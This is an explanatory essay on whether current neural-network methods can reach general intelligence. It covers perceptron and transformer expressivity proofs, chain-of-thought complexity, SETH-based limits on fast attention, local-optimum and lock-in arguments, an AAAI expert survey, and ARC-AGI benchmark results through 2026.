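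The Ingenia theorem concerns a learner that must imitate people and whose only information is what people did. Engineers can also reward a system for proofs that a checker accepts or programs that run correctly. Such a system can learn to do things that nobody in its training data did, and may do them in ways that no person would. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not rule out this route unless someone also proved that a system must reproduce human behaviour to acquire the full range of human abilities.

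## What a network design cannot compute

More data and longer training cannot make a network compute a function that no setting of its weights computes. Even when a suitable setting exists, training may fail to find it, as happened with the parity networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

People often confuse these two kinds of failure. Guerzhoy notes that arguments about language models often rely on comparisons with simpler models, such as perceptrons or n-gram models. An n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary integers because it uses only the last few words, and long enough numbers do not fit in that span. Guerzhoy considers such comparisons arguably fair early in a language model's training, but less accurate as training time and data grow.

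### Perceptrons

A *perceptron* adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the late 1950s, together with a training rule that finds working weights whenever they exist. The only limit on what a perceptron can eventually learn is therefore what it can represent.

A single threshold unit cannot represent *exclusive-or*, a simple function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit has weights w1 and w2 and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0. When only one input is on, the sum is w1 or w2 and the unit must switch on, so both weights must exceed t. When both inputs are on, the sum is w1 + w2, which is more than 2t. Since t is at least 0, the sum also exceeds t, and the unit switches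 on when it should stay off.

Exclusive-or is parity with two bits. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied parity for pictures of any size, using a stronger machine. Its threshold unit receives the outputs of many detectors, each of which can compute any function of the points connected to it. They proved that for the machine to compute parity, at least one detector must be connected to every point in the picture, and that detector could compute parity without the others.

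In the proof, each detector depends on at most k of the n points. Shuffling the points does not change the parity, so averaging the machine over all shuffles gives another machine that computes parity. Its sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The sum must be above the threshold for every odd m and at or below it for every even m, so it switches between the two n times as m runs from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so k must be at least n.

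They also proved a limit on recognising whether a drawing is *connected*, meaning all in one piece. For example, a drawing might have three long parallel lines with a short bar at each end. Each bar joins the middle line to either the top or bottom line. The drawing is connected only if the two bars join different pairs of lines. Otherwise, one line is separate from the rest.

If each detector covers a patch too small to include both ends, the machine's sum is a constant plus one amount that depends on the left bar and another that depends on the right bar. There are two connected drawings and two disconnected ones, and each possible bar appears once in each pair. The sums for the connected pair therefore add up to the same total as the sums for the disconnected pair. So the machine cannot put both connected drawings above the threshold without also putting at least one disconnected drawing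 above it.

Letting detectors see scattered points instead of patches does not solve the problem. Minsky and Papert proved that, as the picture gets larger, at least one detector must see a number of points that grows without limit. People find the task hard too. The book's cover shows two spirals, only one of which is connected, and most people have to trace the lines to find out which.

### The conjecture about more layers

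A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, so researchers knew that larger networks could represent parity, but they had no good way to train them.

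Minsky and Papert judged the extension to many layers to be "sterile", but this was an intuitive judgement and they had no theorem to support it. They called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem, and they allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, an efficient way to compute the gradient for networks with hidden layers. They used it to train networks on exclusive-or and small parity problems, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been misplaced. They had no convergence theorem, and backpropagation can get stuck before it reaches a solution, but people adopted it because it usually worked.

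*Perceptrons* helped to justify a shift away from neural networks that was already under way, according to a 1996 study by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. He called the popular story, in which the book ended this research for more than a decade, the "official history" and found it too simple. Several groups had already moved to other work in the 1960s because they could not train multilayer networks, and symbolic AI was attracting more money and people. In Olazaran's account, some researchers carried on with neural networks throughout the 1970s. Minsky and Papert wrote in the 1988 edition that progress had nearly stopped before their book came out, for lack of theory.

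The theorems were right, but readers who took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general were relying on the accompanying guess, which was wrong.

### A transformer's fixed depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through all of them. In each layer, *attention* lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The model can compute all the positions in a layer at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

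Complexity theorists describe such computations with circuits. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant and a size that grows polynomially as the input grows. The gates in these circuits include *majority*, which is on when more than half of its inputs are on. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers, and they can compute parity by extending the exclusive-or trick. One gate checks whether at least one bit is on, another whether at least two are, and so on, and the last layer alternately adds and subtracts the results.

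William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass through a transformer can compute only functions in TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that logarithm is about 20 bits. They showed that a threshold circuit of constant depth can do the arithmetic in each layer, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth.

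A shell game with five cups is probably outside TC0. Someone hides a ball under one cup, swaps two cups at a time, and asks where the ball is after n swaps. David Barrington's work from the 1980s implies that answering is as hard as any problem in *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Most theorists expect NC1 to contain problems that TC0 does not, but this is a conjecture, and the limit on transformers depends on it. With four cups, the game is known to be in TC0.

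Theorists have stronger results for circuits without majority gates. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* recounts that such a circuit of depth h needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(h−1)) to compute the parity of n bits. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a single pass of a transformer can do no more than these weaker circuits if its precision stays constant as the input grows. Real models do use fixed precision, typically 16 or 32 bits.

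The theorems set no limit for a game of any particular length, so real models may still be able to play the shell game in one pass. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. This handles 1,000 swaps in 10 rounds and a million in 20, and models already have dozens of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a depth proportional to log n is enough for problems of this kind, and also for deciding whether two points in a network are connected. When they trained transformers on such problems, the depth needed grew roughly as the theory predicted.

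Parity again shows that a network may be able to represent a function but rarely learn it. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it computed parity exactly. Training on answers alone seldom finds such weights. One reason, from a 2020 analysis by Michael Hahn, is that attention averages over all positions, so flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes the output by only about 1/n, even though it reverses the correct answer.

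### Writing steps adds depth

A model that writes intermediate steps avoids the limit on depth. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can use a result that took all the layers to compute. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence. In the shell game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, so each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

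Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly give the value of every arithmetic expression, or solve every system of linear equations, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. The proof assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem if it writes out the working. In their experiments, models learned the tasks from worked solutions but did badly when they had to answer directly.

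How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), using a slight generalisation of the standard layer:

| Steps for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with about log n bits of working memory |
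| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, including the shell game |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues give a more direct construction for the last row. A transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T steps, one for the value of each gate. The steps have to contain results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that blank filler tokens leave a transformer inside TC0, because they allow more parallel work but feed no results back into the first layer.

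With enough steps, then, the design can represent any polynomial-time program, including one for human behaviour, if such a program exists. These proofs show that suitable weights exist. The parity experiments explored the separate problem of finding them.

### How many steps a task needs

If the number of steps had to grow exponentially, this way around the limit would be useless in practice. Since 2025, researchers have proved lower bounds on this number, mostly for transformers with *hard attention*, where each attention head attends to one position instead of averaging over many.

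In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025), Pablo Barceló, Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer worked out exactly how many chain-of-thought steps a single-layer transformer needs for some tasks. Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string takes k steps. So does following a chain of k lookups, such as finding someone's manager's manager's manager in a list of who reports to whom.

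Alireza Amiri and colleagues (2025) proved that a model with any fixed number of hard-attention layers must write a number of steps proportional to n to compute the parity of n bits. Their proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend only to those bits. If the model writes too few steps, at least one unfixed bit does not affect its answer, but parity depends on every bit. The bound does not apply to ordinary attention, since Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer uses averaging and computes parity without writing any steps.

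In December 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu used a more elaborate lookup task to prove a limit for ordinary attention without any unproved assumption. To follow L lookups in sequence, a transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length. Adding one more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

None of these bounds is large. A person with a pencil would also need about n steps to work out the parity of n bits. The bounds still show that some answers cannot be both immediate and reliable, and that a model has to generate more tokens for longer problems.

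### The argument from the cost per token

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, and Varin Sikka drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). They start from the fact that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for a prompt of a given length. For example, the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 does about 109 billion arithmetic operations for a 17-token prompt, whether the user asks for a greeting or a proof.

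The number of steps needed to compute attention over a prompt of N tokens grows as N². By the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, a computer can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n². The Sikkas conclude that if a prompt contains a task whose required computation grows as n³ or faster, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one will unavoidably hallucinate. Their examples include multiplying matrices, listing all strings of a given length, and checking that a delivery route is the shortest possible.

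The premise is right, and the conclusion follows if the model has to answer after a fixed number of tokens. But models can write more tokens for harder tasks, and each token adds another pass through the network. A model listing all the strings has to write each one, so its computation grows with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model that can write polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

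The matrix example fails even without extra steps. Two 100-by-100 matrices have 20,000 entries in total, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. The schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while a single attention layer can make up to 400 million comparisons. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0. A model may well get the product wrong, but the limit on computation per token does not explain the error.

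The delivery-route example is the travelling-salesman problem again, and people and conventional software have no fast general method for solving it either. The argument also does not show that a model without enough computation must hallucinate, since it could output "I don't know" instead.

The Sikkas doubted that models that reason at length avoid the problem. Their main reasons were that each step still involves the same limited amount of computation and that the number of tokens usually allowed is far too small for hard tasks. They cited *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models failed completely, even when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving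 the puzzle.

Output limits do matter, because the puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple paper that models could not fit such long lists of moves into their output limits, but did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They asked for each move in separate calls to the model and took a vote among several answers. Their prompts supplied the strategy, so the result shows that the model could carry out a long task, but not that it could work out how to do it.

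Vishal Sikka accepts part of this reply. He told *WIRED* in January 2026 that a pure language model has the limit, but that people can build components around the model to overcome it. On that reading, the argument applies to models that answer in a few tokens without tools, and people no longer use models that way for difficult work.

### Cheaper attention and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

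Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons, and one of a million tokens takes about 10^12. Engineers have proposed many designs that need less computation, and theorists have asked which capabilities those designs must lack.

Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that the time needed to approximate attention closely depends on how large its input numbers are. If they grow more slowly than √log n, where n is the length of the text, the approximation takes little more than linear time. If they grow in proportion to √log n, no method can compute it in n^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ above zero, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

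In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Hantao Yu studied tasks such as finding the two most similar documents in a collection. A transformer can do this, but under the same assumption no program can do it in n^(2−δ) steps. Any design that always finishes within that many steps must therefore fail on some collections.

Both results rely on a problem called *Orthogonal Vectors*. Given two lists of n people each, with a row of ones and zeros recording each person's hobbies, the problem is to decide whether some person on the first list and some person on the second have no hobby in common. The obvious method checks all n² pairs.

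Ryan Williams showed in 2005 how to translate SAT into this problem. Given a list of conditions on 40 yes-or-no variables, the translation splits the variables into two halves of 20. Each half has 2^20, or about a million, possible assignments, and each assignment becomes a "person" whose "hobbies" are the conditions it fails to satisfy by itself. For the condition "A or not C", with A in the first half and C in the second, a first-half assignment gets a 0 if it makes A true and a 1 otherwise. If an assignment from each half can be found with no hobby in common, the two together satisfy every condition and so solve the SAT problem.

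For a formula with n variables, each list has 2^(n/2) entries. A method that solved Orthogonal Vectors in about N^1.9 steps on lists of length N would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out.

The remaining step is to make attention solve Orthogonal Vectors. In a simplified version of this step, attention gives each pair of positions a score s, turns it into a weight e^s, and returns a weighted average of the values stored at the positions.

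1. Arrange the numbers so that the score for two people is −4 ln n times the number of hobbies they share. A pair with nothing in common gets a weight of 1, and any other pair gets at most 1/n⁴.
2. Store the value 1 for each person on the second list. Add one extra position with the value 0 and a weight that is always 1/n².
3. Run attention once for everyone on the first list. Someone who has a match gets an average close to 1. For anyone else, the weights of all n people add up to at most 1/n³, which the extra position outweighs, so the average is at most 1/n.

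A single run of attention thus solves Orthogonal Vectors, so a much faster way to compute attention would also solve that problem much faster. Alman and Song's own proof reaches the precise threshold of √log n by using an approximate version of the matching problem.

### What the refutation left standing

The refutation of SETH removed only the first link in this chain. Williams's *Orthogonal Vectors conjecture* is that no method solves the problem in n^(2−δ) steps when the length of the rows is a large enough multiple of log n. SETH implies this conjecture, but nobody has shown that the conjecture implies SETH, so it could still be true even though SETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors among the consequences of SETH and makes the same point about all of them.

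Alman and Yu had stated that their results follow from either assumption. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that Alman and Song's proof also works directly from the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, so the new SAT algorithms do not undermine it. The translation from SAT runs in only one direction, so a fast method for SAT gives no fast method for arbitrary lists of people and hobbies.

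The conjecture was still open in November 2026. The best known algorithms are only slightly faster than the n² method, and their advantage shrinks as the rows get longer. Researchers still use the conjecture as a working assumption, for instance in *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), a paper on finding the points that are farthest apart in a large set.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lists seven well-known problems on which progress had stalled. An algorithm that Claude discovered led to faster methods for all of them except Orthogonal Vectors and SAT with conditions of unlimited length. SETH has been refuted, but Brunner and colleagues confirm that the corresponding hypothesis for this form of SAT remains open. By Williams's translation, that hypothesis would still imply that Orthogonal Vectors is hard when the rows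 are long.

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis that implied Orthogonal Vectors is hard for fairly long rows. The Hyperclique Hypothesis concerned the search for groups of points in which every smaller group of a given size is linked. The algorithm that refuted it came almost entirely from AI models. Fischer treats such hypotheses as markers of the limits of current algorithms and thinks people should try to overturn them.

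Some evidence does not depend on any hypothesis. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves that circuits of fixed depth need at least n^(2−δ) gates for Orthogonal Vectors, for any δ above zero, once the rows are as long as some power of log n. But these circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. Transformers can also take majorities and averages, and ordinary computers are not limited to a fixed depth, so the proof does not cover the methods engineers would use.

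The assumption behind the limit on fast attention therefore still stands, but it deserves less confidence than it did a year earlier. People used to argue that a fast method for Orthogonal Vectors was unlikely because it would also refute SETH. Now the evidence is mostly that nobody has found one. That was also true of the triangle-finding problem behind the five faster methods. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many had come to regard that problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

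Whether the conjecture is true matters little for general intelligence. If it is true, some exact comparisons over long texts take quadratic time, which companies already pay for. A model that uses less computation could also run for longer by writing more steps. If the conjecture is false, the faster method may be useless in practice. The new algorithm for one of the seven problems takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which saves about 1% at a million items, even if its constant factors are no worse.

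Designs that need less computation face a limit on memory that is firmer because its proof needs no conjecture. *Recurrent* models, including state-space models such as Mamba, read a text once and keep a summary of fixed size. A summary of b bits has only 2^b possible states, so the model cannot reproduce every text of more than b bits. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved this in *Repeat After Me* (2024) and found that transformers also learned to copy text with much less training. Engineers get round the limit by changing the design, usually by adding a few attention layers that let the model look back at the text.

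## Whether current methods are stuck at a local optimum

Many researchers who doubt that current AI methods will produce general intelligence argue, without relying on a theorem, that the field keeps improving the wrong kind of system, so scores rise without bringing the goal closer. They often say that AI research is stuck at a *local optimum*, a position that no single permitted move improves, though better positions may exist elsewhere.

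The phrase "local optimum" has an exact meaning only once someone specifies the positions, the moves between them, and the score of each position.

### A ten-bit trap

Suppose the positions are the 1,024 strings of ten bits, and a move flips one bit. The string of ten ones scores 11. Every other string scores ten minus its number of ones, so the string of ten zeros scores 10 and a string with nine ones scores 1.

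*Steepest ascent* is a search that always makes the move that raises the score most and stops when no move raises it. From 1110000000, which scores 7, it turns the ones into zeros and stops at ten zeros, because every neighbour of that string scores 9. The search reaches the best string from only 11 of the 1,024 possible starts, which are the best string itself and the ten strings with a single zero. From the other 1,013, every step raises the score but takes the string further from the best one.

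If the search could also flip every bit at once, ten zeros would become ten ones, and steepest ascent would reach the best string from all 1,024 starts. Most extra moves would help much less. For example, if the extra move flipped any two bits instead, the search would succeed from only 56 starts.

So a search is stuck only relative to the moves it may make, and anyone who calls AI research stuck should say which moves they are ruling out. In practice, people use the analogy for three quite different searches:

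| Search | Positions | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | Settings of its weights | Small corrections to the weights | The loss, where lower is better |
| Research | Kinds of AI system | Changes that researchers will try | Often benchmark results |
| A technology market | Numbers of users of each technology | One buyer's choice | The value to that buyer |

### Local minima in training

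Gradient descent moves downhill on the *loss surface*, which gives the loss for every setting of the weights. It could get stuck in a shallow valley while a much deeper one exists elsewhere. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled in *Deep Learning* (2015) that fear of this was one reason most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s.

Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that the fear was mostly misplaced for large networks. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of curving up or down, a flat point in a network with a million weights would be a minimum with probability 2^−1,000,000. Nearly all flat points would be *saddle points*, which curve up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass. The directions in a real network are not independent,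 but on certain random surfaces that physicists had studied, flat points with a high loss are nearly always saddles, and the minima have losses close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on images.

Saddle points can still slow training, because the surface around them is nearly flat. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at an ordinary saddle point. A year later, Simon Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past a series of them.

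Du and others then proved that gradient descent can bring the training loss of a very wide network to zero. For one hidden layer, an early version of the proof needed a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would take around 10^18 hidden nodes. No real network is nearly that wide, yet real ones often fit their data, as Zhang's network did even with random labels. Small networks are less reliable. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that poor local minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 hidden nodes. They found in experiments that adding a node or two made training much less likely to get stuck in one, because the extra nodes give the search new directions to move in.

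Local minima are therefore a weak reason to expect training to fail. They also have little to do with the complaint that the field is stuck at a local optimum. Engineers normally stop training a large language model when the budget runs out, while its loss is still falling, so the model has not reached an optimum of any kind. A network that did reach the lowest possible loss would be the best predictor of text, but it might not have general intelligence.

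### When the score misleads

Critics say the field follows a score that leads away from the goal, as in the ten-bit trap. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested how much harm such a score can do. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

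In the experiments, simulated robots controlled by small neural networks had to find their way through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm selected and mutated the networks. One version of the algorithm rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. Another, *novelty search*, rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not, regardless of the goal. A third version selected networks at random, as a control.

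The harder maze had dead ends that ran towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. Within 250,000 attempts, novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3, and random selection solved it in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took about 18,000 attempts on average and rewarding closeness took about 56,000.

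Much of novelty search's success came from a good choice of what to count as new. When Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as alike if they finished at the same distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, robots could always find somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for rewarding closeness to the goal.

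*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for guiding the search. This is plausible for general intelligence, since nobody in 1950 could have guessed that chips for video games would be a step towards it. But the experiments use mazes that the researchers built to be deceptive. They show that a rising score can be worthless as a guide, but not whether this is true of AI benchmarks. AI research also differs from a single run of a search algorithm because thousands of groups search at once and do not all follow the same score.

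### The wrong hill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, compared its early successes to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber can report steady progress all the way to the top. Bender and Koller made a similar point about language models in 2020. They acknowledged that the field seemed to be doing well, because its systems kept beating earlier ones on standard tasks, but asked whether researchers were climbing the right hill.

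In 2024, François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles discussed below, called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to general intelligence. LeCun had used the same metaphor a year earlier. Part of Chollet's complaint was that language models had drawn money and attention away from other ideas. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say. In his view, an intelligent system has goals, acts in the world and keeps learning from what happens next.

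These critics disagree about which approach would do better. LeCun wants systems that learn a model of the world from sources such as video, Chollet wants to combine neural networks with a search for programs, and Sutton wants systems that keep learning from experience for as long as they operate. They could all be right that current methods are stuck at a local optimum, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each relies on a different, contested theory of what intelligence needs.

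### Lock-in

A field might keep using the wrong approach even after many people had noticed the mistake. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies become more valuable as more people use them, because producers gain experience and others make compatible products.

Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten buyers, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next, who also chooses A. After a hundred buyers, A is worth 20, but B would be worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead. No single buyer gains by switching, although everyone would gain if enough of them switched together, which is analogous to flipping every bit at once.

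Sara Hooker applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two such cores and four graphics chips. Today's AI chips are built around the matrix multiplications that transformers need, so a design that needs something else starts at a disadvantage.

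Lock-in is not permanent, however. Neural networks escaped it when the video game industry paid for chips that happened to suit them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, rests on poor evidence that rival layouts are faster. They added that anyone who could profit from a better technology has a reason to pay for the switch. In the example above, an investor could sell B below cost to the first few dozen buyers. Investors in AI routinely accept losses at least that large. Even a strong case for lock-in would not show that a better route exists.

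### The dead-end argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument with four premises:

1. General intelligence requires a certain ability.
2. Systems built with current methods lack that ability.
3. No improvement that still counts as a current method will supply it.
4. The field will go on making such improvements instead of trying something else.

If the first three are true, current methods will not reach general intelligence. The fourth is needed to conclude that the field is stuck.

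AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists abilities that human-level AI may need and current methods may be unable to produce, drawn mostly from works published up to 2019. They include building causal models, learning abstract rules, combining familiar parts in new ways, applying lessons from one task to another, and using common sense. AI Impacts notes that one can question whether an ability is necessary or whether current methods are unable to produce it.

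The first premise is easier to defend when it concerns what a system must be able to do than when it concerns how the system works inside. Gary Marcus, for example, has argued that AI needs mechanisms for manipulating symbols, but a system that handled every task without them would still have general intelligence. The ability to keep learning after training, and to retain what it learns, is a good candidate for a real requirement, because a system without that ability or some substitute would fail at tasks that people take months to master.

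Evidence for the second premise goes out of date. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence, citing DeepMind's AlphaStar as one example. AlphaStar beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, after the equivalent of 200 years of play. But at first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it knew, while even a weak human player copes with a new map. This was a fair description of AlphaStar, but it doesn't show that later networks would have the same limits. Sublime also expects artificial general intelligence to far surpass the most gifted people, which is a higher standard than handling the tasks that people can.

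The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which critics seldom defend separately. They usually describe a failure, explain it by how the system works, and infer that its successors will fail too. A theorem could support that inference, but the theorems about network designs only limit systems that write too few steps before answering or have too little memory. A long period without progress would be some evidence, but not much, because networks that learn parity show almost no progress until just before they succeed.

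AI Impacts also lists arguments that don't depend on the details of the methods. Researchers in earlier decades wrongly expected the methods of their time to be enough, and some fields took centuries to solve their main problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suspected in 2018 that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. This record is a good reason to be less confident in any route, but it applies just as much to the routes the critics prefer.

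### What researchers expected in 2025

Those who call current methods a dead end often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It covered 475 people and was part of a report on the future of AI research. Of those who responded, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

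About two thirds of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. AAAI warns that respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people.

The question is also easy to misread. It was about scaling up all current approaches, but The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline. Someone who expected today's methods to succeed with one or two new ideas added could consistently have answered "very unlikely". Many respondents did expect other methods to matter. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least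 half of a system with human-level reasoning.

According to The Decoder, the 24 experts who wrote the report named gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. But the chapter on embodied AI says there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level performance, and that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

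Nobody has a theorem that settles this question, so experts' opinions are some evidence. But these experts gave their opinions when models that reason at length had only just appeared, and some of those opinions were tested over the following 20 months.

### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorised answers help little. ARC Prize (2024), which Chollet co-founded, started a million-dollar competition based on these puzzles to find out whether general intelligence needs new ideas.

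The early results supported the critics. Language models grew enormously, but even GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the puzzles, while people solved over 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The following month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 3% on it, compared with 60% for an average person, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two untrained people.

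As of December 2025, the highest score ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By the summer of 2026, several models scored around 90%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the solver enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People solved all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

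The scoring made that gap look wider than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a level's score is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared. A model that finishes a level in 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, not 10%. A model can therefore score below 1% even if it solved more than one game in a hundred.

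The later figures in this table are the highest that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for each month. The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 3% (o3) | – |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |
| March 2026 | – | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| May 2026 | – | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
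| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 99.9% (GPT-6) |
| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the test setup. In July, ARC Prize measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, while OpenAI reported 38.3% for the same model with its newest programming interface and two extra settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark is off limits but general settings open to every customer are fair. The distinction matters because software written for one game may not help on another. In an earlier test, with software people had written for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

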